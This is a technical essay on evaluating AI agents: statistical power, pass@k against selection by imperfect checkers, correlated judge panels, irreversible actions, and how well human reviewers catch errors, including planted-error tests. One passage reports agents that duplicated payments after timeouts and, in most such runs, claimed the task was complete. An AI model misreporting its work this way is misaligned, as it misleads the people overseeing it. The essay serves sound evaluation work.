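Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes through their 500 problems are needed to show that one agent is better than another. They accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With typical noise, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 passes per agent, 2 points takes 9, and 1 point takes 36, or 18,000 runs of each agent. Published improvements of 2 or 3 points often rest on a single pass, so some of them may be due to chance.

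That calculation covers only which agent is better on those 500 problems. To compare two agents on work in general, a tester should give both the same tasks, take the difference in success rate on each task, and resample the tasks. *OpenGameEval* uses this method. It works well because a hard task usually lowers both agents' scores, and taking the difference removes much of that effect. It is still hard to tell which agent is better on a single task. If one agent succeeds 12 times in 16 and the other 7 times, two equally good agents would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

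The measure also affects whether an upgrade looks worthwhile. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version that had received further training on this kind of work. The gain in pass@1 ranged from 3.9 points on retail tasks to 14.5 on a bank's internal IT support. The difference in pass@5 was within the noise and the pass@20 scores were almost identical, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The further training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do. A company that lets an agent act on its first attempt would benefit, while one that runs 20 attempts and can always pick out a successful one, if there is one, would gain almost nothing. The averages also hid that the trained version succeeded less often on 28 of the 104 bank tasks, although some of those drops were probably due to chance.

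### When no trial fails

If an agent completes every test run without a failure, its estimated failure rate is zero, but an agent with a small failure rate could easily produce the same result. An agent that fails with probability p on each run has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n independent runs without a failure. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

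To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is at most 0.1%, an agent needs 2,995 runs in a row without a failure (*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, 2026). A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs. According to the paper, setting several separate bounds at 95% confidence does not give 95% confidence that all of them hold together. A company that wants to limit five kinds of refund error at once can set each bound at 99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 cases without a failure for the same 0.1% limit.

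Much smaller failure rates can be measured when each test takes little computing time. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used up to a million evaluations per model on templates for school mathematics problems. On one template, it measured failure rates of 0.025% for one model and 0.061% for another, a difference that an ordinary test would miss. Where a model never failed, the paper put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.00053%. This limit is 5.3/n rather than 3/n because it uses a stricter confidence level of 99.5%. For an agent that takes several minutes per run, a million runs would take years of computing time, although many can run in parallel.

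The rule also depends on what counts as an independent case. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a system that turns written requirements into formal engineering models and repeatedly corrects them until they pass an automatic check. All 604 cases eventually passed, compared with 309 on the first attempt, and the paper concludes that the true failure rate is below about 0.5%. But each case pairs a prompt with one of four language models. If all four models received the same prompts, there were only 151 distinct prompts, and the limit for a new prompt would be nearer 2%.

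The same applies to the refund agent's test. Thirty failure-free runs on each of 100 requests make 3,000 runs, but they support only the claim that the failure rate on untested requests is below about 3%.

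## When an automatic checker chooses among several attempts

The refund agent gets at least one of five attempts right on 94% of requests. The company can send only one of the five, however, and an automatic checker may pick a wrong one. Success after selection is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(at least one attempt is right) × P(the checker picks a right one, given that there is one)

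The first factor is pass@k. The second cannot exceed 1, so pass@k is an upper limit on the success rate the company will see. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, Microsoft Research, October 2026) derives a formula for the whole product.

### The formula and its ceiling

Let t be the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If the agent gets a task right with probability p, then on each attempt:

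- a = tp is the chance that the output is right and the checker accepts it
- f(1 − p) is the chance that the output is wrong and the checker accepts it
- s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that the checker accepts the output at all

Suppose the system makes up to N attempts and keeps the first one that the checker accepts. It keeps a right output on the first attempt with probability a. To keep one on the second, the checker must first reject the first attempt, so the probability is (1 − s)a. For the third it is (1 − s)²a, and so on. Adding up the N terms gives:

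success after N attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The same formula applies if the system makes all N attempts and picks one of the accepted ones at random. The formula assumes that attempts on a task are independent and that t and f stay the same across attempts.

The second factor, 1 − (1 − s)^N, is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted outputs that are right. More attempts do not change it, so the chance of success on the task can never exceed a/s, which is below 1 unless f = 0.

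Suppose the refund agent drafts up to five refunds per request, and its checker accepts 95% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones (t = 0.95, f = 0.2). The formula gives these results for its three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Ceiling (a/s) | Right | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (60% of tasks) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Right 7 times in 10 (30%) | 92% | 92% | 8% | under 1% |
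| Right 1 time in 10 (10%) | 35% | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| All tasks | 91.0% | 90.2% | 7.7% | 2.1% |

The company sends the right refund on 90.2% of requests, compared with a pass@5 of 94%. The difference is the 3.8% of requests where the agent produced a correct draft but the checker did not pick it.

About two thirds of the accepted errors come from the hardest tenth of the tasks. On those tasks, the agent writes nine wrong drafts for every right one, so a checker that rejects 80% of wrong drafts still accepts about twice as many wrong drafts as right ones.

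More attempts make the problem worse, because the easy requests are soon finished and the hard ones remain:

| Maximum attempts | pass@N | Right | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 77.9% | 3.6% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 86.9% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 89.1% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 90.2% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 90.8% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 91.0% | 9.0% | 0% |

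Of the drafts the checker accepts on the first attempt, 4% are wrong. That share rises to 33% on the third attempt and 57% on the fifth. Pass@N improves steadily down the table, so a team that tracked only pass@N would miss this rise.

A better checker helps more than extra attempts. If the company halves f to 10% and stays at five attempts, 91.9% of requests get the right refund and 4.4% a wrong one. Both figures are better than the company could get with the original checker and unlimited attempts.

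A checker also does harm when it rejects correct outputs, especially when there are few attempts. Iyengar examined a coding agent's fixes, which a language model scored before release. With one attempt per bug, accepting only fixes that scored above 0.5 cut the share of bugs resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a good fix that the checker had rejected.

### The cost of a false acceptance

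Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already shown the ceiling with real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They collected at least 200 solutions per model for each problem in HumanEval, the hand-written set of programming problems from the Codex paper, and used its original unit tests as the checker. They then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of hidden tests. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but it would have turned 2.5 into 2.

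For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

The researchers also scored the results with a penalty for mistakes. An accepted program earned one point if it was right and lost between zero and eight points if it was wrong. Accepting no program scored zero, and computing time did not affect the score. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, meaning that the model was not worth using. The best number varied between models, and for some it was much higher when the penalty was small.

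For the refund agent, the same calculation gives a best number of four attempts if a wrong refund costs as much as a right one is worth, two if it costs four times as much, and one if it costs ten times as much. A company that uses pass@k to choose the number of attempts will usually choose too many.

When many tasks share one budget, the order of attempts matters too. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove that trying every task once and then returning to the unsolved ones solves more tasks for the same number of attempts than working on each task until it is solved. The advantage holds with an imperfect checker as long as its two error rates, 1 − t and f, add up to less than 1. For the refund agent they add up to 0.25. This order does not make the later rounds safer, so the company still has to decide when to stop and pass the remaining requests to an employee.

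### What later experiments confirmed and refined

Iyengar tested the formula on public data from 26 models and 175 agent systems, covering mathematics, science questions, programming and software repair. The checkers included unit tests, language models acting as judges, and reward models, which score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. For one programming benchmark, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against both the tests visible to contestants and the full set.

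The main experiment tested whether a team could use a small trial to decide how to allocate its computing budget. A planning program used the formula, together with graded attempts on half of the tasks (typically 32 per task), to choose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On the other half, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. For the coding agent, the planner used no checker for one attempt, a lenient checker for two, and a stricter checker for four or more.

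That is good evidence for measuring the checker before choosing N, but weaker evidence about long runs of retries by agents, because the data contained only 22 attempts per bug by the same agent. The formula also doesn't account for near-duplicate attempts, which could make its forecasts too optimistic.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, confirmed that solutions accepted after more attempts are less trustworthy. They were collecting a model's solutions to mathematics problems as training data, and human experts re-examined a sample that the checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Two language models that re-examined the solutions found far fewer errors, judging 24% and 13% wrong in the last group. A team that uses another model to estimate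 how often its checker is wrong could therefore miss half or more of the false acceptances.

"False positive rate" has two meanings in these papers, so the effect of a stronger agent is easy to misread. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Iyengar measured f, the share of all wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers measured different things, so both results can be true.

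For example, suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and has an f of 31%, 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and has an f of 1.5%, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests are less likely to catch them. An f measured on an old agent may therefore be too low for its replacement.

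If a checker accepts more of a stronger model's wrong answers, a team can compensate by raising the pass mark when the checker gives scores, but unit tests don't allow this adjustment. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers from two Llama models. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset the mark so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, only 9 did.

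### Choosing by vote

Many tasks have no unit tests, so some systems choose the answer that occurs most often. Iyengar reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition mathematics problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each. At least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of the majority vote stayed near 43%.

Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem, so it becomes reliably right or reliably wrong depending on whether that answer is correct. Extra attempts can therefore lower the vote's accuracy on a problem while raising pass@k. With a smaller Llama model on 500 problems, the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, while pass@k reached 88% at 256 attempts.

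A vote can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong attempts give different answers. In that second test, the right answer had a majority on only 20% of problems. On the other problems that the vote got right, the right answer was only the most common of many.

Majority voting would help the refund agent less if its wrong drafts all made the same mistake, such as misreading the 30-day rule. A vote over five drafts would then give the right refund on 85% of requests. No number of drafts could raise that above 90%, because the vote would fail on the tasks that the agent gets right only one time in ten. Voting systems also release an answer every time, so every error reaches a customer unless the company sets a minimum level of agreement.

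### Judges that make the same mistakes

A company might instead use several language models to judge each draft. Many of the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, so a wrong draft gets past most of them more often than it would if their mistakes were independent.

Iyengar's data includes verdicts from eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge drawn at random, raised f from 50.7% to 53.4% and t from 93.1% to 95.5%. Success after selection barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote reduced f and raised t, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

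The formula explains the difference. Dividing the top and bottom of a/s by t shows that, for a given p, the ceiling depends only on f/t. Extra verdicts raise the ceiling if they lower f/t, and they lower the ceiling if they increase acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones.

A common way to describe the overlap is to convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

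effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the judges fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best member scored 6.5 points higher than the panel. Both tests counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be on questions where people also disagree.

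Even the most accurate models tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from different companies were still more accurate, at 93.3%, even though they were worth fewer independent judges than the mixed panel.

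A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops and estimated that together they were worth 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. A company has to measure f for the panel as a whole, because multiplying the judges' separate error rates is only correct if their errors are independent. If two judges each accept 20% of wrong refunds, both will accept 4% if their errors are independent, but 13% if their errors on those refunds have a correlation of 0.56. A simple program that compares the refund with the order total may help more than a third judge would, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

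### Attempts that cannot be discarded

Everything so far assumes that a rejected attempt has no consequences, which is true of a draft but not of an attempt that sends an email, pays a customer or deletes a file. If the refund agent paid the money during each attempt and the checker looked only afterwards, the agent would make about 39 wrong payments per 100 requests with up to five attempts, compared with 18 if it tried only once. It would also pay some customers twice, because the checker rejects 5% of correct refunds.

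Running the attempts side by side does not solve this if they share a live system. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, give the example of one attempt deleting a record that the others still need to read. Companies often cannot make a separate copy for each attempt because the system is too large or its data is confidential, so the researchers simulate the attempts instead. For each action the agent proposes, a simulator built on a language model looks up the relevant records in the real system, without changing them, and predicts what the action would return. The agent then carries out only the selected attempt. Simulation makes resampling possible on more tasks, but it adds another source of error. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, success with DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 67% with one simulated attempt to 89% with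 sixteen. On office tasks involving three applications, it rose only from 13% to 23%.

Even an agent designed to act only once may have to retry. If a payment request times out, the agent cannot tell whether the payment failed or only the confirmation was lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated cases with faults of this kind. When only the confirmation was missing, leading models checked the records first, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still on its way, it did not yet appear in the records, and the same models repeated the action in 56% of cases. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

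Idempotency keys are labels that let a receiving system recognise a repeated request. In a test with four models, offering keys for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key, so the software around the agent should attach the key and reuse it on every retry.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) points out that keys, which only prevent repetition, do not stop a wrong payment or deletion that the agent makes for the first time. To catch these errors, the checker has to examine the proposed action before it takes effect. If the checker cannot do this, the company should assess the agent as one that acts without review.

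### What to measure and report

A claim that relies on a checker should give five figures, here with the values for the refund agent:

| Figure | How to obtain it | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| t | Share of right outputs that the checker accepts | 95% |
| f | Share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts | 20% |
| N | Maximum number of attempts per task | 5 |
| Success after selection | Run the whole system on new tasks and grade what it releases | 90.2% of requests |
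| Accepted errors | Count the wrong outputs in the same run | 7.7% of requests, or 7.9% of accepted outputs |

The grades must come from something more reliable than the checker, such as a more thorough set of tests or a careful expert. If the company grades the refund agent with its own checker, every accepted draft counts as right and the measured error rate is zero.

The company also needs to know how t and f vary with difficulty. Iyengar found that judges' error rates on GPQA changed with question difficulty, and that forecasts using one average rate predicted about twice the real benefit of extra verdicts. The company can avoid this problem by directly measuring how often the selected attempt succeeds, and can use t and f to decide whether to improve the checker or the agent.

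Estimating f well requires many wrong outputs, and an accurate agent produces few. The refund agent is wrong on 18% of attempts, so the company would have to grade about 560 attempts to find 100 wrong ones. If the checker accepts 20 of those 100, the 95% Wilson interval for f runs from 13% to 29%, even if the 100 errors are independent. With five attempts per request, the rate of accepted errors could then be from 5.6% to 10.0%.

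## When a person reviews every result

Suppose the refund agent makes one attempt at each request, and an employee approves or rejects the draft before any money moves. The agent's pass@5 of 94% then has no bearing on the outcome, because there are no other attempts to choose from. Its pass^5 of 65% doesn't matter either, since a mistake on one request can be stopped without affecting the next. What counts is the released-error rate introduced earlier, with p for pass@1 and d for the catch rate:

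released errors = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If employees catch 70% of the wrong drafts, the company sends a wrong refund on 18% × 30%, or 5.4%, of requests. This assumes they correctly handle the requests whose drafts they reject.

### Rejected work and review time

An employee who rejects every draft has a catch rate of 100%, but the agent then saves no work. A company should therefore also report the share of correct drafts that reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 10% of correct drafts, they reject a correct draft on 8.2% of all requests, in addition to the 12.6% where they reject a wrong one. About two in five rejected drafts are then correct.

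Review time limits how much time an agent can save. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to write one. Even if every draft were acceptable, using GPT-5 would make the work at most 3.6 times as fast.

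Lijo also combines time and errors into a break-even cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. Suppose an employee takes 10 minutes to handle a refund by hand and gets 2% wrong, while reviewing the agent's draft takes 3 minutes, including corrections. The agent saves 7 minutes per request but adds 3.4 errors per 100 requests. The agent is worth using only if a wrong refund costs the company less than the value of 7 / 0.034, or about 206, minutes of the employee's work.

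### Showing the reviewer several drafts

Pass@k is relevant when the employee sees several drafts and can choose among them. With five drafts, the success rate can reach the refund agent's pass@5 of 94%, but only if the employee recognises a right draft among wrong ones. The employee also has to notice when all five are wrong.

Both are difficult on the requests where a choice of drafts would help most. When the agent gets a task right only 1 time in 10, five drafts include at least one right one 41% of the time, and in 80% of those cases only one draft is right. If the other four all make the same mistake, an employee who trusts agreement will choose one of them.

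An imperfect reviewer can let through more errors when given five drafts instead of one. Suppose the employee reads the drafts in order and sends the first that looks right, accepting 90% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones. By the formula for automatic checkers, the company sends a wrong refund on 10.4% of requests, nearly twice the 5.4% with a single draft. The rate rises because most of the extra drafts the employee reads are for the hard requests.

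Comparing drafts side by side might work better, because the differences show reviewers where to look. A participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked for this kind of comparison, but the researchers did not test it. A company that wants to rely on pass@k here should measure how often its reviewers send a correct draft when choosing among k.

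### How many errors people catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in another two, and had a silent defect, which passed the checks, in the remaining two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

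Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they catch. Time spent was more informative, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Participants did more than run the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they examined a risk related to the task's requirements in only 40. Their work produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, and they recognised it in 30 of those.

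In one task, for example, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The 39% applies to defects that had already passed automatic checks, so it is probably lower than the catch rate for all of an agent's errors. Some participants also said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

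Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves, and one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 got the wrong answer. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the correct answer.

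The researchers next showed people finished answers with three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can misread a price while following a sensible plan, and a flowchart draws attention to the plan.

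In the final study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and compared it with the original. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the original. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole difference came from right answers, of which they rejected two with the original display and none with the new one. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would think the new display had made review safer.

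### Why the catch rate changes

Half the answers in that final study were wrong, but a company would hope to deploy an agent that makes far fewer mistakes. Psychologists have long studied how people search for rare things, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

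*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. The effect also occurs in professional screeners and radiologists. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

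Lapses of attention may also contribute to misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and concluded that wandering attention was the main cause of the misses. The remedy depends on the cause, since a break may restore attention but would not necessarily change how much evidence a reviewer demands.

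Adding reviewers does not always catch more errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, a majority vote is more likely to miss it than a single reviewer is.

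These experiments used images that people can judge in seconds, while checking a refund means comparing an order with a policy. The direction of the effect may well carry over, but the size may not. A similar effect may appear in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter group had only six people, so the result is tentative.

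Workload affects the catch rate through the time available for each draft. Lijo uses a standard formula from search theory:

chance of finding an error within V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error when one is present. If κ is five minutes, an employee who spends six minutes on each draft catches 70% of the errors. If requests double and leave only three minutes per draft, the employee catches only 45%, and the refund agent's rate of released errors rises from 5.4% to 9.9%.

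The same model shows why a sensible reviewer might check a better agent less. Suppose the agent is wrong with probability q, a released error costs c minutes and a caught one takes R minutes to repair. The reviewer chooses V to minimise the total expected time, which, apart from a part that does not depend on V, is:

V + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q × e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R). The left side is the rate of released errors, which therefore does not depend on the agent's error rate, q. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the reviewer releases errors in 0.85% of drafts whether the agent is wrong on 10% or 2% of them. As the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 92% to 58%, and review time falls from about 12 minutes to 4. In this model, a better agent saves review time but does not reduce released errors until its error rate drops below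 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

Lijo tested part of this model on AI reviewers. A Claude model reviewed 40 financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and 12 of the briefs had one wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12 errors. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and caught only 3 of the 12. It corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so it missed errors only because it checked less. The experiment shows that overestimating an agent's accuracy can lower the catch rate even when the errors stay the same. It does not show how much a human reviewer's checking would change.

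The errors also change from one agent to the next, so a catch rate measured on the old agent may be too high for the new one. In the coding study, the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If the new agent stops making the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, much as unit tests catch a smaller share of a stronger model's wrong programs.

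### A better agent and a less effective reviewer

Suppose a company replaces an agent that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 98% of the time. Its employees caught 70% of the old agent's errors but catch only 30% of the new one's.

| | Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Released errors | Wrong results per 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 10% | 70% | 3.0% | 150 |
| New agent, if the catch rate had stayed the same | 2% | 70% | 0.6% | 30 |
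| New agent, with the lower catch rate | 2% | 30% | 1.4% | 70 |
| New agent, if nobody caught anything | 2% | 0% | 2.0% | 100 |

The upgrade halves released errors, but a company that assumed reviewers would keep catching the same share of errors would have expected a drop of four fifths. If it had planned to correct 30 wrong results, it would have 70 to correct.

A fall from 70% to 30% is a large assumption. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, a much greater change in how often targets appeared lowered detection from 93% to 70%. Harder errors and shorter reviews could add to the drop, but no study described here measured the combined effect of all three.

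The last row of the table gives a test for upgrades. If the new agent's error rate before review is below the old system's released-error rate, the upgrade reduces released errors even if reviewers stop catching any. Here the upgrade passes because 2% is below 3%. An upgrade from 90% to 95% would fail because 5% is above 3%, and the company would need the new catch rate to tell whether released errors had fallen.

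### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can measure d by planting known errors among the drafts that its employees review. Airports already test their luggage screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that insert images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage. When a screener reports one, the system immediately reveals that the image was fake. Screeners whose monthly detection rate falls below a set standard must take more training.

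For the refund agent, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect wrong drafts from the agent's trials, where someone has established the right answer independently.
2. Sort them by type and difficulty, and plant each kind in proportion to how often the agent makes that mistake.
3. Put them into the normal queue at random times, with the same layout and evidence as other drafts. The software must block the payment if an employee approves one.
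4. Count a planted error as caught only if the employee rejects or corrects the draft because of that error.
5. Over the same period, record the time spent on each draft and the share of right drafts that employees reject.

The share of errors that reviewers catch can change considerably with the mix of errors. Suppose employees catch 90% of wrong amounts but only 40% of wrong decisions about eligibility. In a test with equal numbers of each, they would catch 65% of the errors. If three quarters of the agent's real mistakes concern eligibility and the rest concern amounts, they would catch 52.5% in actual use.

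The test should also include things the agent left out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were information that Litvak had deleted. Human reviewers might also find missing facts harder to notice than wrong ones. The refund agent, for example, might write a draft that doesn't mention an earlier refund on the same order.

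In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a planted-error test on 12 people with teaching experience, who were checking an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers replaced some of the scores with wrong ones and told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not that any had been planted. Participants rated how far they agreed with each score. Between a planted error and a correct score, their ratings favoured the correct one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that they could often tell the two apart, but a catch rate would measure the share of errors they rejected. The researchers had discarded 8 of the 34 altered scores for reasons such as the error being impossible to verify from the video alone. This made the test fair to the reviewers, but a company whose agent makes mistakes that employees cannot check should keep such cases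 in its own test, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

The estimate of d needs an interval. If employees catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval is 60% to 78%, so the refund agent's released errors could be between 3.9% and 7.1%. If they catch 14 of only 20 planted errors, the range for released errors widens to between 2.6% and 9.3%. Both calculations treat the errors as independent. If a few employees review all the errors, the company should compute the interval by resampling whole employees, as it would resample whole tasks when testing the agent.

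When an automatic monitor works alongside the employee, the test can cover both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor human reviewers identify, and the time from an agent's action to its correction. As with a panel of judges, testing the two together avoids assuming that their errors are independent.

### Objections to planted errors

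Planting errors can change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. The students detected it more often in the original images when 50 images known to contain it were added to a block of 250. Further experiments suggested that the extra images worked by making the target seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones. Epping and colleagues found a similar effect among 290 people labelling blood cells online. When the share of cancerous cells among images with feedback rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

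The distortion is smaller if planted errors are rare compared with real ones. An agent that is wrong on 2% of 5,000 monthly requests makes 100 errors, so planting another 100 in one month would double the number that employees see. Spreading the same 100 over a year would add only 8%. Alternatively, the company could plant errors permanently. The measured rate would then describe the conditions under which employees work, but only as long as the planting continues.

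Permanently planting test cases among the results might even improve review, although the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies for missed rare targets in one set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. In an experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

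Another objection is that reviewers may recognise a planted error because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), airport screeners rated a sample of planted threat images and reported visual artifacts in 24% of them. Using the agent's own past mistakes largely avoids this problem, but the company can reuse only the mistakes that somebody found, and those may be easier to spot than the rest. Lijo likewise warns that planted defects can make reviewers appear to catch a larger share of errors than they really do.

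Auditing approved work shows how often reviewers catch real errors. Suppose employees review 1,000 of the refund agent's drafts, stop 126 wrong ones and approve 792. A specialist then carefully re-examines 200 of the approved drafts and finds 14 wrong, which implies about 55 errors among all 792. The catch rate is therefore 126 / (126 + 55), or 70%, with a range of 58% to 79% because of uncertainty in the audit. This method needs no planted errors, but it requires a larger audit when the agent is accurate. If only 1.4% of approved drafts were wrong, the specialist would find about three mistakes in 200.

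A company can check its reviewers' catch rate more cheaply with its own record of defects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each defect during review, after review but before use, or once the output is in use. Dividing the defects found during review by all defects found gives an upper limit on the catch rate, because some defects are never found. If employees catch 80% of planted errors but the limit from the defect record is 60%, the planted errors were probably too easy, and the company should not claim a catch rate above 60%.

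## When only doubtful cases go to a person

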